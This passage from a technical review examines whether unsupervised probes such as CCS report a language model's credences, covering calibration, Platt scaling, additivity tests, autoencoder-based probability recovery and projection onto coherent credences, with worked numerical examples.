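On BoolQ, CCS was right about two thirds of the time, but its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a probe would get by always answering 0.5. The penalty for its confident errors outweighed the gain from its correct answers. The modified loss didn't help on BoolQ. On IMDB, it did slightly better than CCS, but so did ordinary dropout without the new term, so the improvement may have come from dropout or from removing the confidence loss.

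Platt scaling improved the Brier score on both datasets. With a positive slope, it can't change how the probe ranks the statements. It can still raise accuracy, as it did on BoolQ, because the offset moves the point at which the probe switches from "No" to "Yes".

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can follow any rising curve, which makes its poor result on IMDB surprising. Tao and colleagues suggest that it overfitted and that the curve was harder to fit on IMDB. Another possible cause is reversed probes. Platt scaling can correct a reversed probe with a negative slope, but isotonic regression can't slope down, so it can do little better than give every statement 0.5. If 5 of the 13 IMDB probes (one for each wording of the question) were reversed when the curves were fitted, the average accuracy would be about 73% and the average Brier score about 0.15,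 close to what Tao and colleagues found. This explanation fits BoolQ less well.

For questions that nobody can label, a researcher would have to fit the slope and offset on other questions and then apply them to the unlabelled ones. The students tested this between IMDB and BoolQ in both directions. Scaling fitted on IMDB left the results on BoolQ almost unchanged, but scaling fitted on BoolQ made the results on IMDB much worse, lowering accuracy from 86.7% to 71.5% and raising the Brier score from 0.113 to 0.192. The test covers only one model and two quite different tasks, but it is evidence that a few labels on easy questions can't set the scale everywhere.

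Tao and colleagues also varied the strength of the confidence loss. With the standard loss, most outputs lay near 0 or 1. Without a confidence loss, they clustered around 0.5. Raising the smaller output to the sixth power instead of squaring it gave a distribution in between. A researcher can therefore change how confident the probe looks by adjusting an exponent, without changing the language model.

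### Confidence on questions without a right answer

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a probe's outputs are less extreme when the model should be unsure, which the studies above don't do. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they mixed mathematics problems, which have right answers, with political claims, which don't, and compared the spread of the scores on each.

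The mathematics came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The political claims took typically liberal or conservative positions on issues such as the right to bear arms. The researchers had another language model rewrite the claims so that none could be marked objectively right or wrong. A good method should score correct solutions very high, incorrect solutions very low and political claims in the middle.

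All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, in the version without further training after pretraining. For a probe, the score was the difference between the positions of a contrast pair's two members. For a prompting method, it was the difference between the log-probabilities of a positive and a negative answer. They tested these methods, among others:

- CCS, and the first principal component of the differences
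- zero-shot prompting, and a "bootstrapped" version in which the model's own earlier answers serve as examples in the prompt
- a probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers
- a probe trained on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus a labelled loss for the easy ones
- weighted combinations of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components

Labels on the actual task were used only to train a probe that set a ceiling on performance. This probe was trained to output 1 for correct solutions, 0 for incorrect ones and 0.5 for political claims.

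They measured ranking by the AUROC on the mathematics problems. To compare confidence, they calculated how much of the variance in the scores came from within the mathematics problems. If G stands for the mathematics scores and P for the political ones, with means m and n, this relative confidence is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(m − n)²].

Suppose the mathematics scores are 2 and −2 in equal numbers. If the political scores are 0.5 and −0.5, the relative confidence is 94%. If they are also 2 and −2, it is 50%. If every political claim scores 4, it is 33%, because the last term lowers the relative confidence when the two kinds of question have different average scores. Multiplying all the scores by 10 changes none of these figures, so the measure ignores the scale of the outputs, which the confidence loss distorts. It tests whether distance from the middle reflects uncertainty.

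Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems, but the relative confidence of every label-free and easy-to-hard method was below 60%. If the two kinds of question have the same average score, 60% means the political scores are spread about 80% as widely as the mathematics scores. Adding labelled easy questions or combining many probes didn't solve the problem.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the mathematics questions from the politics questions, with the subject probably playing the same role as the added words "Banana" and "Shed". Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematics solutions well but was overconfident about the politics. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that it ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. One of the weighted combinations had a low AUROC on the mathematics.

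These results count against the defence that CCS outputs are on the wrong scale but still rank answers by confidence. On this dataset, an output's distance from the middle of the scale did not separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of questions is unrealistic, and that the two kinds differ so much that some methods sorted them by origin. A probe trained only on mathematics might rank the solutions by confidence quite well.

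The test is also a less clear measure of whether a probe reports credences than of whether it gives users what they want. The model may have a firm attitude to a political claim even though the claim has no objective answer. If Llama 3.1 had absorbed strong political opinions from its training text, a probe that reported them faithfully would fail the test. The labelled ceiling's success doesn't show that the model lacks such opinions, because that probe learned from examples to output 0.5 for political claims and could have done so by detecting the subject, whatever the model's attitude. Using events after the model's training data ended, as in TYMES, would avoid this difficulty, although the model could still have good reasons to expect some of them.

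Two other sets of experiments in the paper test whether the probe finds the right property. When the prompt for a GSM8K problem mentioned a professor's answer, chosen at random to match the correct or the incorrect solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. These experiments used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Cluster normalisation, which had recovered much of the lost accuracy on film reviews, made no appreciable difference here.

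The researchers also varied the share of correct or safe examples in the training data. Mean subtraction assumes that this share is about half. If every claim is true, every text that affirms its claim is also true, so subtracting their average can remove the difference the probe needs. On sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled number comparisons reached 0.87 with the larger model. On GSM8K, CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were correct but, surprisingly, no worse when all were incorrect.

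### Calibration to the truth and calibration to the model

Most of the improvements reported for these repairs are in accuracy or AUROC, which don't measure whether 0.7 is the right number. The Brier scores in the student report do depend on the number, but they compare it with the true label rather than with the model's credence. A lower score on IMDB means that the outputs better predict whether a review is positive.

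Matta, Naphade and Zou point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that even trivially incoherent estimators can be well calibrated, and that calibration depends on which questions the researcher uses. For example, a probe that gives 0.6 to every statement can be calibrated on a list that includes both a statement and its negation, although those two probabilities sum to 1.2. Matta and colleagues tested widely used estimators of language models' confidence and found systematic violations of the conditions for coherent belief, even in estimators that appeared well calibrated.

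Platt scaling could still produce credences if the researcher fitted the slope and offset to known credences instead of to the truth. Suppose a label-free direction orders statements by the model's credence, and the log odds of that credence rise linearly along it. Two statements with known credences would then be enough. A researcher might use statements about chance, on the assumption that a competent model has a credence of 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads and 5/6 that a fair die won't land on six. If these statements were at positions 1 and 4, the slope would be 0.54 and the offset −0.54, and a statement at position 6 would have a credence of 0.94. She wouldn't need to know how the coin or die landed. But she would have to assume that the scale for coins and dice also holds for medicine and history. In the students' experiments, the scale didn't carry over even from questions about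 passages to film reviews.

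## Can the laws of probability fix the numbers without labels?

The laws of probability might determine the slope and offset that Platt scaling finds with labels. CCS uses only the law that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one, which doesn't fix the scale of the outputs. The law for three or more exclusive outcomes is much more restrictive.

### From two outcomes to three

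Suppose a model's credences are coherent, but a probe reports g(p) where the credence is p:

g(p) = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

The function g turns a credence of 0.6 into 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, and the credence of 0.4 in the negation into 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. The two outputs still sum to 1. This holds for every p, because replacing p with 1 − p only swaps the two squares in the formula. Applying g doubles every logit. Tripling the logits, halving them or reversing their signs would also preserve the sum.

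Suppose three horses run a race that exactly one of them will win, and the model's credences that each will win are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | First horse | Second horse | Third horse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's credences | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Logits doubled | 0.500 | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.714 |
| Logits halved | 0.500 | 0.396 | 0.333 | 1.229 |
| Signs reversed | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 2.000 |

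Every row passes the negation test, but only the first passes the additivity test, which requires the probability that one of two exclusive outcomes occurs to equal the sum of their probabilities. The reversed probe fails the additivity test, so this test, unlike the CCS loss, can also determine which end of the probe's direction means "true".

No rescaling g that changes the credences can pass every such test. Take a fair lottery with n tickets and one winner, where the model's credence in each ticket is 1/n. The n outputs are equal and must sum to 1, so g(1/n) = 1/n. The output for "one of these m tickets will win" must be the sum of m of those outputs, so g(m/n) = m/n, and g leaves every fraction unchanged. The output for a larger credence must also equal the output for a smaller one plus the output for the difference, which can't be negative. So g never decreases, which means it can't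 change the numbers between the fractions either.

The proof needs many sets of outcomes. With only the horse race, a rescaling that turned 0.3 into 0.35 and 0.2 into 0.15 would still give probabilities that sum to 1. But if a researcher already knows that only the scale of the logits is wrong, one race is enough. Halving the logits of 0.500, 0.155 and 0.059 makes the probabilities sum to 1 and restores the original credences, so she can find the right scale without the labels that Platt scaling requires.

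When one outcome is a clear favourite, a probe trained on additivity could reduce its loss by letting its weights grow, as a CCS probe does. If the credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, doubling the logits lowers the sum to 0.86, but multiplying them by 20 brings it back to 0.9997, because the outputs are then almost exactly 1, 0 and 0, which are coherent probabilities. Including races where no credence is above 0.5 in the training data prevents this. With credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, for example, all three outputs approach 0 as the weights grow, and so does their sum.

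### When the error isn't a matter of scale

A real system can do well on negation and worse on additivity. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, on 160 items. Each item had three exclusive labels, such as "entails", "contradicts" and "neither" for a pair of sentences. The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14.

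Squeezing the outputs towards one half can't fully explain the sum above 1, although it would produce one, as in the row with halved logits. A squeeze would have raised the average for "the label is X" above a third, and that average was 0.38. But it would also have lowered the average for "the label is not X" below two thirds, and that average was about 0.67, where it should be. Jev gave too much probability to questions of the form "the label is X", and no single slope can correct that.

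A model's credences could be incoherent in the same way. A faithful probe's outputs would then be incoherent too, and forcing them to be additive would move them away from the model's credences. Using additivity to set the scale therefore assumes that the model is coherent, much as using ground-truth labels assumes that it is calibrated.

### Other probability functions

Even perfect additivity doesn't show whose probabilities a probe reports. Suppose the average reader of the racing pages gives the three horses 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These numbers satisfy every law of probability, as do the model's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and so would an average of the two sets. Additivity can therefore exclude distorted versions of the model's credences but not someone else's credences.

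Additivity does exclude some of the properties that satisfy negation consistency. Suppose 40% of readers expect the first of three horses to win, 35% the second and 25% the third. No horse has a majority, so a probe for "most readers believe this" would give all three 0, and the values would not sum to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein list "believed by most Westerners" among the structures that satisfy coherence. Taken strictly, that property can violate additivity, though the share of people who hold each belief can satisfy it.

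Their more general point, that many structures other than belief are coherent, still holds. Another of their examples is truth in some other possible world. A probe that reported what was true in a world where Napoleon won at Waterloo would be coherent on every combination of sentences, because the facts of any consistent world obey the laws of probability.

### Recovering probabilities from activations

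*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) built a label-free method on the negation rule and tested the numbers it produced, not just their order. The questions were about dice, so the true probabilities were known. For example, "What is the probability of rolling a 5 on a 6-sided die?" was paired with the same question about rolling any other number. The method was trained on 1,728 such pairs and tested on 480 more, which used combinations of dice not in the training set. The main experiments used the final-layer activations of Google's Gemma-2-9b-instruct at the last token of each question.

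The method uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses each activation into ten numbers called latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the activation from them. The encoder outputs the mean and spread of a distribution for each latent variable, and the decoder receives a random draw from each distribution. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), called the prior.

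Zhu and colleagues added a second step that alternates with the first. It reverses the sign of the first latent variable and leaves the other nine alone:

(z₁, z₂, …, z₁₀) → (−z₁, z₂, …, z₁₀).

The decoder must then produce the activation for the complementary question. To do this well, the first latent variable, z₁, must contain what changes between an event and its complement, and the other variables must contain what stays the same, such as the number of dice. Reversing the sign of log odds turns a probability p into 1 − p, so Zhu and colleagues interpret z₁ as the log odds of the event and apply the sigmoid to it.

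They encoded each question separately, so the sum of the two probabilities tests coherence. If they had computed the complement's probability by reversing z₁, the sum would be 1 by construction. They measured incoherence as the distance between this sum and 1. The results on the test questions were as follows.

| Source of the probabilities | Average incoherence | Correlation with true probabilities | Mean squared error |
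|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's stated answers | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, each pair divided by its sum | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from z₁ | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-reversal step | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones, but no more accurate. Dividing each pair of stated answers by its sum made them at least as coherent as the recovered probabilities, without using the activations. The paper reports no significant difference in incoherence between the two methods, but their 95% confidence intervals are far apart, with incoherence lower for the divided answers. Asking Gemma about both events in one prompt and letting it reason first did better still, with almost no incoherence and an error of 0.07.

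The sign-reversal step matters. When Zhu and colleagues removed it, leaving an ordinary autoencoder, no latent variable clearly changed sign between an event and its complement. They used the one that came closest, and its probabilities were about nine times as incoherent as those produced with the step.

The labelled probe's failure is limited evidence about labels, because the probe may have overfit. Each of Gemma's activation vectors contains 3,584 numbers, more than the 3,456 training questions (counting the complements), so a linear probe could fit the training set almost perfectly without learning anything that carried over to other dice.

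Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model may lose information about probability when it writes its answer. The stated and recovered probabilities were equally accurate, which gives this little support. They also correlated strongly with each other (0.90). This is encouraging for the view that z₁ measures a credence, since z₁ tracked the model's answers more closely than it tracked the truth. But Gemma computes its next token from the last token's activation at the final layer, so z₁ may contain the answer that the model was about to write. Because the questions ask for a probability, that answer could be the result of a calculation about dice, which is different from the model's confidence in a statement such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya".

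With Meta's Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, the method reduced average incoherence from 0.24 to 0.07 on the training questions, but the mean squared error rose from 0.097 to 0.113.

The results from Gemma's earlier layers show that probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. At layer 25, the recovered probabilities were about as coherent as on the test questions, but their correlation with the true ones was −0.76. The method had found roughly the right variable with the wrong sign, so it gave likely events low probabilities. Incoherence was lowest, at 0.014, at layer 10, the earliest layer tested, where the correlation was −0.47. Checking that the probabilities of each event and its complement sum to 1 can't detect a reversal, but checking the sum across all the faces of a die could. If each face of a six-sided die got 5/6 instead of 1/6, the total would be 5 instead of 1.

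### Whether the prior sets the scale

In a standard normal distribution, 95% of values lie between −1.96 and 1.96. As log odds, these limits correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. If the latent variable matched the prior, about 95% of the method's probabilities would therefore fall in that range, whatever the language model's credences were.

The other parts of the training don't prevent this. If the encoder doubled both z₁ and its random spread, and the decoder halved the result, the rebuilt activations would be the same. The reversed value would still decode to the complement's activation. Only the penalty for departing from the prior would change, so the prior determines the scale.

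Zhu and colleagues justify the prior by pointing out that its mean is 0, which fits the rule that the log odds of an event and its complement should sum to 0. But this negation rule doesn't determine the prior's width. A normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 fits the rule too, and it would put 95% of the probabilities between 0.003 and 0.997.

They also chose two numbers by hand, multiplying the penalty for departing from the prior by 5 and using a "temperature" of 5 to convert log odds to probabilities. Dividing the log odds by 5, as usual, would narrow the prior's range to 0.40–0.60, while multiplying by 5 would widen it to 0.00006–0.99994. In either case, the number they chose has a large effect on how confident the model appears.

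The scale also affects measured incoherence. Suppose the log odds of an event and its complement sum to 0.4 instead of 0. If both probabilities are near one half, their sum will differ from 1 by about 0.1. Dividing the log odds by 5 would reduce that difference to about 0.02 without improving the latent variable. A fair comparison of two methods' coherence has to account for how spread out their outputs are.

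Additivity could replace the hand-picked scale in this study. The training questions included single rolls of a 17-sided die. Without a temperature, the prior's range suggests that every face would have a probability of at least 0.12, so the 17 probabilities would sum to more than 2. A researcher could adjust the scale until the probabilities for each die summed to 1, without knowing whether the dice were fair. Zhu and colleagues propose adding more laws of probability, such as the rule for conjunctions, in future work.

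### The nearest coherent credences

A researcher can also impose the laws after training, by replacing incoherent outputs with the closest coherent ones. This method, called projection, uses a strictly proper scoring rule but no outcomes. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved what it guarantees.

Their theorem starts from a list of credences, one for each of several statements. Each possible outcome makes every statement true or false, which gives a list of 1s and 0s. In the horse race, the possible lists are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A list of credences is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible lists, so the coherent lists form a solid shape with the possible outcomes at its corners (for the race, a triangle). The scoring rule determines how distance to the shape is measured, which for the Brier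 score is the sum of the squared differences.

With doubled logits, the outputs are 0.500, 0.155 and 0.059, which sum to 0.286 less than 1. Adding a third of this shortfall to each output gives the nearest coherent list, 0.595, 0.251 and 0.154. The Brier penalties below are summed over the three statements.

| Winner | Outputs with doubled logits | After projection | Model's credences (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
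|---|---|---|---|
| First horse | 0.278 | 0.250 | 0.380 |
| Second horse | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.780 |
| Third horse | 1.160 | 1.133 | 0.980 |

Projection lowers the penalty by about 0.027 whichever horse wins, so a researcher can be sure of the improvement before the race. Predd and colleagues show more generally that, under any continuous strictly proper rule, every incoherent list has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every possible outcome, and no coherent list has such an alternative. The last two columns are both coherent, so neither has a lower penalty in every row. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) extends the argument to infinitely many statements.

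The reason is an inequality that resembles Pythagoras's theorem. If f is the incoherent list, π its projection and c any coherent list, then

distance from c to π ≤ distance from c to f − distance from π to f.

The list c can be any coherent list, including the model's credences if they are coherent. Projection therefore brings a probe's outputs closer to those credences even if no one knows what they are. In the example, it cuts the squared distance from 0.041 to 0.014. But c could also be the average reader's credences, and the squared distance to them would fall by at least the same minimum amount. Because projection moves the outputs closer to every coherent list, it can't help us choose among them.

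Projection also doesn't undo the rescaling. It corrects the sum by adjusting all the outputs, including any that were right. For example, the probe correctly reported the model's credence of 0.5 in the first horse, but projection changed the output to 0.595.

When a model's probabilities are inconsistent, a researcher without labels can tell that something is wrong but may not be able to tell which number to correct. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for the probability of a claim, then asked separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it, such as the chance that a source is careful and the probability of the claim if it is. In every model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when it was further from the calculated one. Potash notes that this is partly automatic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Where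 the gap was large, the direct answers had the larger average error for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the calculated answers did for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The result of projection also depends on the scoring rule. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives an example in which the credences in three exclusive outcomes are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. With the logarithmic score, the nearest coherent credences are 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89. With the Brier score, they are 0, 0.305 and 0.695. Each set is guaranteed to score better than the original credences under its own rule, but the laws of probability give no reason to prefer either set.

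Hess and Levine also give an algorithm for finding the nearest coherent credences. It starts by giving every possible outcome the same probability, then adjusts these probabilities step by step to bring the credences they imply closer to the original ones. This is quick for a horse race. But the number of possible outcomes doubles with each logically independent statement, so 20 such statements have over a million.

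### Training on the distance to coherence

CCS already uses a form of projection. Hess and Levine show that its consistency loss, (p + q − 1)², is twice the squared distance from the outputs p and q to the nearest coherent pair. CCS computes that pair after training by averaging p with 1 − q. For example, averaging changes outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.75 and 0.25, which lowers the Brier penalty summed over both texts by 0.005 whichever text is true.

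They propose extending the loss to larger groups of statements, including conjunctions and disjunctions, but report no experiments with probes. They are also unsure what should replace the confidence loss. One option they suggest is to measure indecision by the highest entropy of any probability distribution that agrees with the credences. Penalising this entropy would again reward outputs near 0 and 1.

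Even the coherence loss can favour extreme outputs. Suppose a probe should output p for a statement and 1 − p for its negation, but random noise with standard deviation S affects each logit. Hess and Levine calculate that, with a distance based on the logarithmic score, the expected loss is about S²p(1 − p)/2. For S = 0.5, this is 0.031 at p = 0.5 but 0.011 at p = 0.9, because the sigmoid is steepest where its output is 0.5, so the same noise changes the output more there. A probe could therefore reduce its expected loss by reporting a credence of 0.5 as 0.9.

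The probe could also shrink its weights, which would reduce both the noise and the signal and bring every output close to 0.5. The Stanford students' outputs clustered there without the confidence loss. Neither solution would give valid probabilities for a three-way race without a favourite, because the outputs should sum to 1, but three outputs of 0.5 sum to 1.5 and three outputs near 0 sum to almost 0.
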